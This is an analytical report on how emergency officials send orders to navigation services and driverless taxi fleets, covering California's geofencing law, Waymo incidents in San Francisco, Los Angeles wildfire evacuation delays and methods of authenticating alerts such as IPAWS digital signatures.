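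The maps would have helped, but FireGuard produces one only about every 15 to 45 minutes, so the polling arithmetic applies to them too. If every gap were 30 minutes, the next map would come an average of 15 minutes after a change in the fire. Uneven gaps with the same average length make the wait longer, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If gaps of 15 and 45 minutes alternated, three-quarters of changes would fall in the long gaps and the average wait would be almost 19 minutes.

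People on the ground did have some evidence. At 12:55 a.m. a sheriff's deputy reported a burning house west of Lake Avenue. According to Los Angeles County, it was the first burning house there that damage records confirm. One burning house didn't prove that the main fire was coming, since falling power lines had probably started many of the earlier fires in Altadena. Between 1 and 2 a.m. crews were dealing with about 30 new building fires. The command post was also busy with a warning that fire at NASA's nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory could be catastrophic.

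At 2:18 a.m. a chief officer at the command post overheard on the radio that the fire was running east and west in the mountains. He saw at once that more of Altadena needed evacuation orders and began choosing zones with a representative of the county emergency management office. They passed the list to the county emergency operations centre at about 3:00, and staff there sent the orders at 3:25.

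Citygate Associates concluded that commanders, given what they knew, had not been late in requesting the orders, and that the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue only after 5 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025) cited a state-commissioned timeline as further reason to ask why the orders took so long. Eighteen people died in west Altadena. In an earlier county-commissioned review, field staff recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that the evacuation extend west along the foothills. Commanders didn't recall this, and Citygate Associates couldn't confirm it. The messages it found from that half-hour concerned Sierra Madre, a town at the other end of the fire.

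Much of the disagreement is about which event to measure the delay from. The orders came 67 minutes after the radio report, two and a half hours after the first confirmed house fire, and more than five and a half hours after the fire's westward run in the mountains. The shortest figure is a fair measure of how quickly the command post reacted, but the longer ones matter more to a resident of west Altadena.

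The Sierra Madre messages also show a delay in confirmation, even though texting the request took seconds. At 11:30 p.m. the officer directing operations texted the incident commander the codes of two evacuation zones to add. The commander answered within a minute that they were already in the queue. The county had actually issued orders for both zones at 11:08, so the officer was asking for orders that residents had received 22 minutes earlier.

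### Which steps cost the most

The hypothesis is that people take longer to decide on a road closure and enter it than systems take to transmit it. The reviews provide only an indirect test, because they record the timing of evacuation orders in more detail than that of road closures. The table compares the intervals in the reviews with Waze's figure for a closure that an agency has already entered.

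| Interval | Minutes | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades: first call to first evacuation request | 56 | Assessing the fire and deciding |
| Palisades: first request to first orders | 42 | Clarifying, choosing zones, issuing |
| Eaton: first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue to radio report | 83 | Working out where the fire was going |
| Eaton: radio report to list of zones | 42 | Deciding and choosing zones |
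| Eaton: list of zones to orders sent | 25 | Preparing and sending messages |
| Waze: closure entered to closure shown | 1–4 | Processing |

The evidence supports the hypothesis about decisions, because in both fires deciding and choosing zones took far longer than Waze's processing normally does. If someone had copied the Eaton orders into a closure feed, and polling and processing had taken a slow ten minutes, that would have added about 7 per cent to the 150 minutes since the first confirmed house fire.

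The evidence that data entry caused delay is weaker. The closest measurement is the 25 minutes at the Eaton operations centre, which included writing and sending alerts for 13 zones as well as any typing. LAFD reports avoidable delays later in the Palisades fire because staff had to update one map system to match another as residents returned, but it doesn't say how long the delays were. Turning each evacuation notice into road closures by hand would certainly have been a lot of work. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county commissioned, counts 51 notices for the Palisades fire and 158 for Eaton.

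The hypothesis also leaves out detection, which was the longest step at Eaton but is hard to separate from decision. The deputy who reported the burning house had detected something, but more than an hour passed before an officer with the power to act concluded that the fire was moving west. Aircraft or live satellite maps could have shortened that hour. At the Palisades fire, commanders had helicopters and a correct early warning, and most of the delay came afterwards. McChrystal Group found no single point of failure, but found that county policies contradicted each other on who could decide on an evacuation.

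Transmission can still be the slowest step. A misspelt street name can leave a closure waiting for a volunteer, and a mobile network outage can stop it from reaching phones at all. Waze's figure of one to four minutes covers only closures that went through normally.

The most promising remedy is to make decisions before the fire. In the worked example, the chief can find the trigger distance by multiplying the fire's speed by the total latency. At 100 metres a minute and 27 minutes, the chief should order the closure process to start when the fire is still 2.7 kilometres from the road. FEMA's *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance* similarly includes evacuation zones and decision points in a plan that agencies prepare in advance. The wind may change after the town has closed a good escape route, making the closure unnecessary, so the plan should close the canyon to incoming traffic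 first.

The clerk can also draw the closure in advance and leave it inactive. If the chief needs two minutes to decide and the clerk one minute to activate it, the total in the example falls from 27 minutes to 15. Waze's polling, checking and delivery would account for six of the 15, so a faster connection would start to be worth paying for.

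## Emergency orders to driverless fleets in California

Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has let emergency officials order a driverless car company to direct its whole fleet out of an area. A navigation company can ignore a closure feed and a driver can ignore the app, but the law removes both choices for driverless cars, at least on paper. No other existing arrangement comes as close to officials giving binding, real-time orders to deployed AI systems.

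The law grew out of San Francisco's experience with driverless taxis. In August 2023, state regulators let Cruise, which General Motors funded, run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had stalled at intersections, blocked emergency crews and been in a collision with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. It instead negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in Cruise's fleet. None of these measures could clear individual cars from the scene of a fire. In 2024 the legislature responded to the city's public safety officials by passing AB 1777, which created section 38751.

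### Who can send an order, and how

Any "emergency response official" may send an emergency geofencing message. The term includes, but is not limited to, dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, so a new patrol officer qualifies as well as the fire chief. The emergency must be sudden and unexpected and require immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

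The official can send the order by any commonly available means of communication and can identify the place by a street address, an intersection, coordinates or another customary description. The chief could presumably text it from her car, which is much easier than drawing a closure for Waze. But the fleet has to avoid an area, and someone at the company may have to guess its extent from a single address or intersection. "Canyon Road at First Street" could mean the junction or the three miles of road behind it. A town with two driverless taxi companies may also have to send the order twice, in whatever way each company prefers. The law sets no procedure for checking that the sender is genuine.

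Officials must arrange to send these messages before an emergency. They first have to notify the company, which then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the information both sides need. As with Waze's partner programme, a town that waits until a fire starts will be too late. Wildfires also bring in crews from other counties, whose commanders may never have made arrangements with the company running driverless taxis in the area.

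Each message must state an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can extend it if necessary.

For individual cars, the law separately requires each company to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads. A remote operator who knows what those vehicles are doing must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must be able to reach an operator just as quickly through a voice device in the vehicle. Heavy commercial trucks, which the DMV first admitted to its permit programme in April 2026, are exempt from the voice device rule but not from the rules on the telephone line or geofencing messages.

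| Rule | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a sender | The company receives the official's notice | The official has the necessary information | 30 business days |
| Telephone line | The official calls | An operator answers | 30 seconds |
| Voice device in the car | The official asks for an operator | The official reaches one | 30 seconds |
| Geofencing message | The company receives the message | The company issues direction to its fleet | 2 minutes |

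All four clocks stop when the company responds. None of them measures how long a car takes to move.

### Two minutes to an instruction

Suppose a driverless taxi is 1.5 kilometres inside the canyon when the chief's message reaches the company, and the company uses its full two minutes, which meets the legal deadline however long the taxi then takes to leave. At 30 kilometres an hour, the taxi needs three minutes to reach the canyon's mouth, so it is out five minutes after the message. In a queue of evacuees moving at 5 kilometres an hour, it needs 18 minutes and is out after 20. If the queue isn't moving, the taxi doesn't get out at all. A fire advancing 100 metres a minute would travel 500 metres in five minutes and two kilometres in 20.

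The instruction works much faster on taxis that haven't yet entered the canyon, because the company only has to change their routes. Taxis already inside have to get out through the traffic that the fire has caused. This is another reason for the chief to set a trigger distance and act early, while most of the taxis are still outside.

The two-minute deadline is for directing the fleet, not for clearing the zone. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis*, an unsigned web article, wrongly describes the law as requiring vehicles to clear the zone within 120 seconds. The California DMV's announcement of its April 2026 rules correctly describes the duty, but only after stating that any driverless vehicle inside the zone "must exit" and that no others may enter, so a fire crew that read only the first part might expect a street with no driverless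 vehicles.

The law also doesn't require a company to acknowledge the message or report when its last car has left the area, so the chief would have to call the company or send someone to check. Companies must already monitor the status of every driverless vehicle on the road, so replying with a list of the cars still inside the area would take little extra work.

### What the DMV took out of its draft

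The rules that the DMV formally proposed in April 2025 were stricter than the law. They defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless vehicles could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. The revised text, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), defines it as an area that a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid for the period that the official sets or extends.

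According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the agency made the change because commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute. For the same reason, it narrowed the definition of an emergency, which had included any risk to public safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms both changes. The driverless vehicle industry won several other amendments in the same revision, but this one also pleased San Francisco, which wanted tougher rules overall and welcomed the closer match with the statute.

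The new wording matters most for a car that can't move. Under the April 2025 version, a taxi trapped in the canyon would have been operating in a prohibited area even if the company had told it to leave at once. Under the adopted rules, the company meets its duty by giving the instruction. This is fairer to a company whose car is stuck behind a fire engine, but it weakens the incentive to keep cars out of places where they are likely to get stuck.

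The change also matters if an official forgets about the order. Suppose the chief sends a three-hour order at 5:20 p.m. and the canyon is still burning at 8:20. Under the April 2025 version, the taxis would have stayed out until her department let them back in, perhaps days after the fire. The adopted rules end the company's duty at 8:20 unless she extends it, so the taxis may return while the road is still burning.

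The official, who is the busiest person at the fire, therefore has to remember when the order expires. A generous first estimate of its duration would help, but the law requires a reasonable estimate and provides only for extending the order, not for ending it early. A call from the company to the official ten minutes before the order expires would be a better safeguard.

San Francisco was less happy that the DMV deleted another requirement in the April 2025 version, for a signal visible from outside the car that would tell emergency crews when the car was driving itself and when it would stay stopped. The DMV accepted the industry's arguments and kept only an indicator inside the cabin, according to SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), a letter from the city's transport agency.

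The letter describes firefighters who reached an overturned car near a freeway ramp and found as many as five or six driverless vehicles stopped close by. They couldn't tell whether the vehicles would move, so they set up barriers to protect themselves and the injured. A geofencing message would have directed those vehicles to leave, but the crew needed them to stay still.

### Who checks the response times

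The city's main procedural complaint was that companies certify their own compliance with the 30-second rules when they apply for permits. SFMTA wanted monthly figures on how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer. A company with a poor record might then have to improve before it could add cars or enter new territory. The December 2025 draft did not include the monthly reports or make expansion depend on response times.

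The city's objection was about telephone calls, but the statute does even less to ensure compliance with the two-minute rule. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, the DMV may not renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, voice devices and manual overrides, but the certificate doesn't have to cover geofencing messages. A company that took ten minutes to direct its fleet would be breaking the law, but the statute contains no routine check that would reveal it.

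San Francisco also wanted a deadline for company staff to reach a disabled car. Its dispatchers and first responders had waited up to 90 minutes, sometimes while several vehicles were obstructing an emergency. The state set no deadline. Companies didn't have to send anyone, as Damon Conklin, a lobbyist for California's cities, pointed out in August (Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Police officers and firefighters can move some cars themselves, but the city objected to making them act as "valets" at public expense.

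A new law addresses much of this criticism. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists the bill as enacted on 30 September 2026 but operative only from 1 July 2028. Companies will then have to send local technicians as soon as an emergency official asks for them, and the DMV must set guidelines for how quickly they should arrive. Companies will also have to give the DMV quarterly data on their responses to officials' requests, and the DMV will publish summaries. Until then, a city that wants independent figures can time its own calls.

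### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, two days after San Francisco sent its letter, a massive power cut disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. The fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

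The longest wait was 106 times the 30-second limit, which wasn't yet in force. But faster answers would probably have solved only part of the problem. There were about 51 long stops for every call, so dispatchers could have asked about only a small share of them. Assuming each stop needed three minutes of a remote operator's attention, the total would have been about 80 hours of work. Many cars may have restarted without help, but a company that staffs its phones for an ordinary evening can't meet that demand.

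A telephone line works well when one car blocks a street, but when a single cause stops hundreds of cars, the calls arrive just as the operators are busiest. SB 1246 will require companies to have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they may need at once. In a fleetwide failure, companies will also have to tell local authorities immediately the location and status of their cars, so that dispatchers don't have to learn of each blocked street from a separate call.

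A geofencing message would have helped, because the company could have stopped sending cars into the blacked-out area. But to obey an order to leave, cars already inside would have had to cross one dark junction after another, which they were failing to do. An order to pull over somewhere harmless and wait would have been more useful, but the law doesn't provide for one that covers a whole area. Officials can tell a fleet to leave or avoid a place, and they can have cars immobilized or moved one at a time. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, and the company has since updated them to handle blackouts better.

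The DMV learned of such stoppages only from social media and news reports. Its new rules require companies to report each case in which a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time.

San Francisco doubts that companies can judge well when their driverless cars are in the way. SFMTA describes an incident in which driverless cars came too close to an emergency scene and did not move. The explanation given was that emergency crews were too close to the cars. The city suggested checking company reports against fire and police department reports, which seems sensible.

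### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Section 38751 had been in force for three days when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. Tow trucks had to remove some that ran out of power. The cars were only part of the problem that night, and the city's transport agency apologized for its own failures, including half-mile queues for buses.

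Nobody sent a geofencing message, according to Live in the Future. The city may not have had a working way to send one. If its officials had given notice on 1 July, the day the law took effect, Waymo would have had until about mid-August to provide the necessary information.

A message would have done little for the cars already in the car park. Waymo could have complied fully with the law by telling them to leave within two minutes, but they could not have moved because other vehicles and pedestrians surrounded them. An order to avoid the area earlier in the evening could have kept many of them from arriving. But the law covers only sudden and unexpected events, and a fireworks crowd on 4 July is neither, so the law would not have allowed an order until the gridlock had become an emergency.

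When a car can't drive itself out, someone has to move it manually. In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Lurie wrote that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" that night. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter but gives no details of the failures, so it isn't clear whether the equipment was faulty or officers had trouble using it. Either would be serious, because the override is the last resort when the message and the telephone have failed. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

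Some residents wanted driverless cars kept away from big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work in the short term but not permanently, because cleaners still have to get home at night and emergency room staff have to reach the hospital.

### A planned zone for Fleet Week

San Francisco tried the short-term measure in October for Fleet Week, which includes an air show. The city barred Waymo and Zoox, a rival driverless taxi company, from all of the Presidio and a large part of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. Viktoriya Wise, the transport agency's director of streets, said the decision reflected "lessons learned" from 4 July. The city had never done this for Fleet Week, but according to KQED it is common for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival.

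A planned zone avoids most of the difficulties of an emergency one. Officials and companies can agree on the exact boundary days ahead, and the companies can remove all their cars before the crowd arrives. A planned zone resembles the closure that the fire chief's clerk draws in advance and leaves inactive. The air show zone probably relied on arrangements with the companies rather than section 38751, since an air show is not an unexpected event.

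No published account measures how well the Fleet Week zone worked. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about a wildfire, in which nobody can choose the boundary a week ahead. The city could learn more from a drill in which a dispatcher sends a practice message for a few blocks on a quiet morning, then records when the company gives the instruction and when the last car leaves. Repeating the drill in heavy traffic would show how much longer the cars take to leave.

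### No emergency message on record

Live in the Future stated in late July 2026 that nobody had yet sent an emergency geofencing message under section 38751, and no news report of one seems to have appeared as of early December.

Officials may still have used the power. Neither they nor the companies have to publish the messages, and an order that kept three taxis away from a house fire probably wouldn't make the news, though one issued during a large evacuation would be more likely to. No results have been published yet for the two-minute rule, so nobody outside the companies and agencies can say how often a message would arrive in a usable form, or how long a fleet would take to clear a street in practice.

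The federal government has also taken up the problem. In early July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to driverless vehicle companies about a "pattern" of interference with first responders and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). It wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Live in the Future quotes the letter's description of vehicles that drove straight into emergency scenes or failed to recognize flares, smoke and fire, and adds that NHTSA named no penalties.

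The same article reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July, after an empty one drove into a fire scene because it couldn't detect heavy smoke. If that is right, it is a good argument for geofencing, because a message from the fire chief reaches the company whether or not the car can recognize smoke.

Later in July, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would create a 24-hour hotline, standard emergency procedures and "digital geofencing" across the country, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo supports the bill, saying that minimum guidelines would give the industry and emergency services a consistent framework. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said that "a lot of these things" were already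 in place in his city, but he didn't say that anyone had used a geofencing message. Congress should ask for the results of a drill before it copies the California model.

### The freeway ban as a slower kind of order

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways by changing the company's deployment permit, Potter reports. Acting through a permit distinguishes a regulator's power from an emergency official's. The DMV could limit the order to freeways because the April rules let it restrict a fleet without suspending the permit, an option it did not have with Cruise.

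The legal ground was an "imminent hazard". The December 2025 text of the rules defines this as an operating condition substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury unless the DMV acts before it finishes investigating. The DMV can therefore stop the cars before it knows why they are entering construction zones.

DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones with people and equipment present, despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that the November incident on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto. The lack of harm is relevant, but the definition concerns how likely a severe injury is, and an earlier fix had already failed.

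| | Emergency geofencing message | November freeway ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A dispatcher, police officer or first responder | The DMV |
| Reason | A sudden emergency | Repeated dangerous behaviour |
| Where it applies | The location in the message | All California freeways |
| Speed | Company must direct its fleet within two minutes | Six days after the first November incident |
| How it ends | The stated duration runs out | Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem |
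| Known use | None reported | In force since 11 November 2026 |

The two orders also end differently. The geofencing message expires without further action, after which the cars can return, while the freeway ban continues until Waymo satisfies the DMV, which gives the company a strong reason to keep working on the problem. An emergency order can't depend on the company in the same way, because a taxi company can't prove that a fire is out. But the law could require the company to check with the official before it sends cars back.

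Neither power was suited to preventing the November incidents. Construction closures are usually planned, so they don't meet the law's definition of an emergency. The highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280 consisted of patrol cars moving along the freeway, which an address or intersection can't describe. In both cases, the driverless cars had to recognize cones or police vehicles on their own.

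For construction zones, at least, California could plausibly address the problem by requiring driverless fleets to use roadworks data. Most states already publish this data in a standard format, but in the United States it is usually only advisory. European law already requires traffic information services to include official restrictions. Under a similar rule, companies would no longer be free to ignore a closure published before their cars reached it. The data would have to be accurate and current, and the cars would still need to recognize closures that nobody had entered.

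## How a recipient can tell that an order is real

Suppose a driverless taxi company receives a text message at 5:20 p.m.: "Brush fire. Keep all cars off Canyon Road until 8:20. Fire Chief." The employee on duty has two minutes to direct the fleet and has never spoken to the chief. She wants to know whether the chief sent the message, whether a fire chief may give this order, and whether Canyon Road is in danger.

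A recipient has to check who sent an order (authentication), whether the sender had the authority to give it (authorization) and whether its details are right (correctness). An order can pass one check and fail another. An impostor may report a real fire, and a real fire chief may name a road in the next county, where she has no authority, or the wrong road in her own county.

The strongest check in common use is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. A valid signature would show that someone used the fire department's key and that nobody had changed the message since. If the company keeps a list of what each department may order, it can also use the signature to find the right entry and check that the department may give this order. But the signature can't show that the sender had the department's permission, and it provides no evidence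 about the fire.

### Telephone calls and text messages

In the text Counsel Stack publishes, California's geofencing law permits "commonly available communication methods" and doesn't require a code, a signature or a named contact. Any protection against fake orders has to come from the set-up period before the first message. The company could use that period to agree on a code word or collect a number for each dispatch centre, but the law doesn't require this.

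Authorization is harder still to verify, because the statute's broad definition of an emergency official doesn't confine officials to their own town. After confirming that a message came from a real police officer, a company may still have to work out whether an officer from 200 miles away has the authority to clear a particular street.

The best simple check is to call the dispatch centre on a number the company already has. But the call counts toward the two-minute limit, so an employee who spends 90 seconds waiting for the dispatcher has 30 seconds left to direct the fleet.

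### Passwords on closure feeds

Waze fetches a town's closure feed from the town's server. If the town puts a password on the feed, the password proves that Waze is a permitted reader but doesn't prove the town's identity to Waze.

Waze identifies the town by the web address that the town registered. If the address uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, Waze can also check that it has reached the right server and that nobody has altered the file on the way. Waze also accepts unencrypted connections, which don't allow these checks.

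A registered address is much better evidence than a text from an unknown number, but it authenticates only the file as a whole, not each entry. Someone who got into the clerk's account could add a false closure, and it would reach Waze looking like all the others.

### How IPAWS checks an alert

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), the US government's gateway for emergency alerts. An official submits one message, and IPAWS passes it to mobile phones, radio and television stations, and weather radio. President George W. Bush ordered its creation in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina exposed weaknesses in public warnings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). IPAWS is meant to warn people, not to command machines, but it makes most of the checks that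 the taxi company can't.

FEMA issues each member agency a digital certificate, a file that links the agency's name to the public key that others use to check its signatures. FEMA's *IPAWS Adoption Checklist* (2015) describes sending the certificate by email and giving its password by telephone, so someone who broke into the mailbox would still lack the password. Before it can alert the public, the agency must also apply separately for permission to send particular types of alert in a particular area, and a designated state official must sign the application, according to FEMA's instructions for new members.

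The alert is written in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), whose current version the standards body OASIS published as *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010). A shortened, invented alert for the canyon might look like this:

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>canyon-fire-0417</identifier>
  <sender>alerts@canyontown.example</sender>
  <sent>2026-10-14T17:20:00-07:00</sent>
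  <status>Actual</status>
  <msgType>Alert</msgType>
  <scope>Public</scope>
  <code>IPAWSv1.0</code>
  <info>
    <category>Fire</category>
    <event>Evacuation Immediate</event>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Extreme</severity>
    <certainty>Observed</certainty>
    <eventCode><valueName>SAME</valueName><value>EVI</value></eventCode>
    <expires>2026-10-14T20:20:00-07:00</expires>
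    <area>
      <areaDesc>Canyon Road</areaDesc>
      <polygon>34.1010,-118.5050 34.1100,-118.5050 34.1100,-118.5000 34.1010,-118.5000 34.1010,-118.5050</polygon>
      <geocode><valueName>SAME</valueName><value>006037</value></geocode>
    </area>
  </info>
  <!-- The digital signature goes here -->
</alert>
```

Recipients rely on the signature to tell who sent an alert, because anyone could type the `sender` line. FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance (IDG)* (2024) requires a signature on every public alert. The sending agency's software reduces the message to a digest, a short number that changes if any character of the message changes, and uses the agency's secret key to turn the digest into a signature. IPAWS recalculates the digest from the message it receives and checks it against the signature with the agency's public key. If someone has moved one corner of the polygon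 that outlines the alert area, or even added a space between two tags, the digest won't match the signature and IPAWS stops processing the alert.

IPAWS also checks the alert against the agency's profile, which lists, for each route, the types of alert the agency may send and the areas it may alert. If a county may send evacuation alerts to broadcasters but not to phones, IPAWS rejects only the phone alert. These limits reduce the damage a thief could do with one county's certificate, but they can also obstruct honest officials. When a fire crosses the county line, the fire chief may have to ask the neighbouring county to alert its own side.

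The time in the `sent` line must be within five minutes of the current time. This prevents most attempts to resend a copy of a genuine order later, because changing the time on the copy would invalidate the signature. An alert to phones must also expire within 24 hours.

IPAWS then distributes the alert, records the time of every step, and reports to the agency whether each mobile carrier accepted the alert. California's geofencing law does not require a taxi company to send such a receipt. But the IPAWS report covers carriers, not phones, so it is better evidence that the alert was delivered than that anyone read it.

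Some broadcasters' equipment checks the certificates again, so those stations must keep them current. TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Releases New Digital Certificate Bundle* reports that one manufacturer's customers had to replace a set of certificates before it expired on 14 April. A station that did not replace them might reject genuine alerts. In 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, ordered better security for the broadcast system and proposed requiring authentication of all alerts before transmission, which implies that some are still sent without it.

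The certificate belongs to the agency, and the agency's own software manages staff accounts. IPAWS records the username that this software supplies, but the signature shows only which agency sent the alert, not whether the employee who sent it was authorized.

| | Call or text message | Closure feed | IPAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of who sent it | A voice, a number or an agreed code | The registered web address | The agency's signature |
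| Limit on what the sender may order | The employee's judgement | Waze's review of the partner | Listed areas and alert types |
| Protection against alteration | None | The encrypted connection, if used | The signature |
| Protection against reuse | None | The latest file replaces the last | The five-minute limit |
| Evidence that the danger is real | None | None | None |

A CAP message can also be private, with named addressees, so the format could carry an order to a taxi company as well as a warning to the public. The company could already read public alerts in the IPAWS feeds, and FEMA is testing a service that would push alerts to subscribers so that they don't have to poll. A signed evacuation alert for the canyon would be good supporting evidence that a text message sent in the chief's name was real.

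### Genuine alerts that were wrong

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones and broadcasters across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". An FCC investigator said the midnight shift's supervisor had decided to run a drill without notice. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, found that the employee who sent the alert had missed or misunderstood the words that marked the exercise as a test, and believed the threat was real. The agency had first reported that the employee sent a real alert instead of a test.

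Checking the sender could not have caught this mistake, because the agency was genuine and nobody had altered its message. Most broadcasters received the alert within seconds and relayed it, and the FCC told the Senate that this was how the system should work.

The alert went out at 8:07 a.m. At 8:13 the state's warning centre began to cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting*. A cancellation stops further transmission, but it doesn't tell people who already have the alert on their phones that it was false. The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20 but didn't send one through the alert system until 8:45, which was 38 minutes after the alert.

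Staff spent some of that time writing the correction and asking FEMA whether they could use IPAWS to retract an alert, although the Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that they needed no permission. Their agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Its software also let one person both send and verify an alert, and the agency now requires two people. A colleague who knew about the drill would have stopped the alert, but one who had misheard the same words might have approved it.

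At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County officials sent an evacuation warning for an area around the Kenneth fire, in the San Fernando Valley. They had set the target area correctly, but the warning went out as a false alert to phones across the county of about 10 million people, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires had started.

The polygon had disappeared before the alert reached IPAWS. These alerts must include a county code, but a polygon is optional, according to a user guide from OnSolve, an alert software company. An alert with a code and no polygon is therefore a valid alert for the whole county, and Los Angeles County had permission to send one.

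*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), an announcement from Garcia's office, blames the misdirected alert on a software failure at Genasys, the county's supplier. Genasys believed a network disruption had stopped the polygon from uploading. The company could never reproduce the error, and its representative, Danforth, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) he didn't know whether the software was at fault. Garcia's office also found that the alert was vague about the location, which made it harder for people far from the fire to tell that it wasn't meant for them.

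Genasys has since added a warning that appears when an alert is about to go to the entire county. A more general safeguard would be for the receiving system to send back the area it received, before acting on it. The taxi company could reply, "Directing 14 cars off Canyon Road, First Street to Ridge Road, until 8:20." A chief who meant another road would see the mistake at once.

Los Angeles County cancelled its alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. Ontario was slower in 2020, taking 108 minutes to send a correction after a false alert about a nuclear power plant, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

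For days afterwards, some phones in Los Angeles kept receiving alerts that were no longer active. Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that mobile phone equipment had stored the alerts during power cuts and sent them when it came back on. Garcia's report, published six weeks later, instead attributed the alerts to network overload, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. Old alerts confuse people, and an AI system that acted on an old stop order could stop again after officials had allowed it to restart. The FCC's 2026 proposal includes a universal identification number for alerts, so that equipment can recognize and block duplicates.

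### Forged requests from real accounts

Technology companies have more experience with forged official messages than taxi companies do. Police can send a company an emergency data request, which asks for a customer's information immediately and without the usual review. Criminals have forged these requests to obtain people's personal information.

The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were probably breaking into American and foreign government email accounts and using them to send fraudulent requests for data. In December 2023, some criminals told companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the companies handed over the data. In another case, PayPal refused a request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number. The FBI doesn't explain how PayPal recognized the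 request as false.

An employee who checked only the address would have found a real government account. A stolen signing key would cause the same problem, because a signature shows that someone used the key but not who did. This is a good reason to give such keys to few people and to limit what each key can authorize.

The FBI advised companies to check that the laws cited in a request fit the authority that supposedly sent it, and to contact the sender and the originating authority if in doubt. Calling the authority on a number already on file is safer than replying to the message, since the reply may go to a criminal. The FBI also urged stronger login protection for government email accounts. It credited longer passwords and other measures introduced in early 2023 with reducing successful break-ins.

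Fraudulent data requests and forged geofencing messages both rely on urgency to discourage questions. Whether to check before obeying depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A taxi company that has cleared the wrong street can send its cars back in, but a company that has handed over someone's address can't get it back.

### When a check is worth the delay

Let p be the chance that an order is false and H the harm from obeying a false one. A check takes d minutes, and each minute of delay to a genuine order does harm h. If the check catches every false order, it pays when

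p × H > d × h

(Strictly, delay does harm only when the order is genuine, so the right-hand side should be multiplied by 1 − p. This makes little difference when false orders are rare.)

The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In the first, a false order keeps taxis off a street for an hour, while a delayed genuine order leaves them in the way of fire engines. The second is an order to halt an AI service that millions of people and businesses use.

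| | Clear a street | Halt an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the order is false (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm from obeying a false order (H) | $2,000 | $500 million |
| Expected harm without a check (p × H) | $20 | $5 million |
| Length of the check (d) | 3 min | 10 min |
| Harm per minute of delay (h) | $500 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the delay (d × h) | $1,500 | $1 million |
| Check before obeying? | No | Yes |

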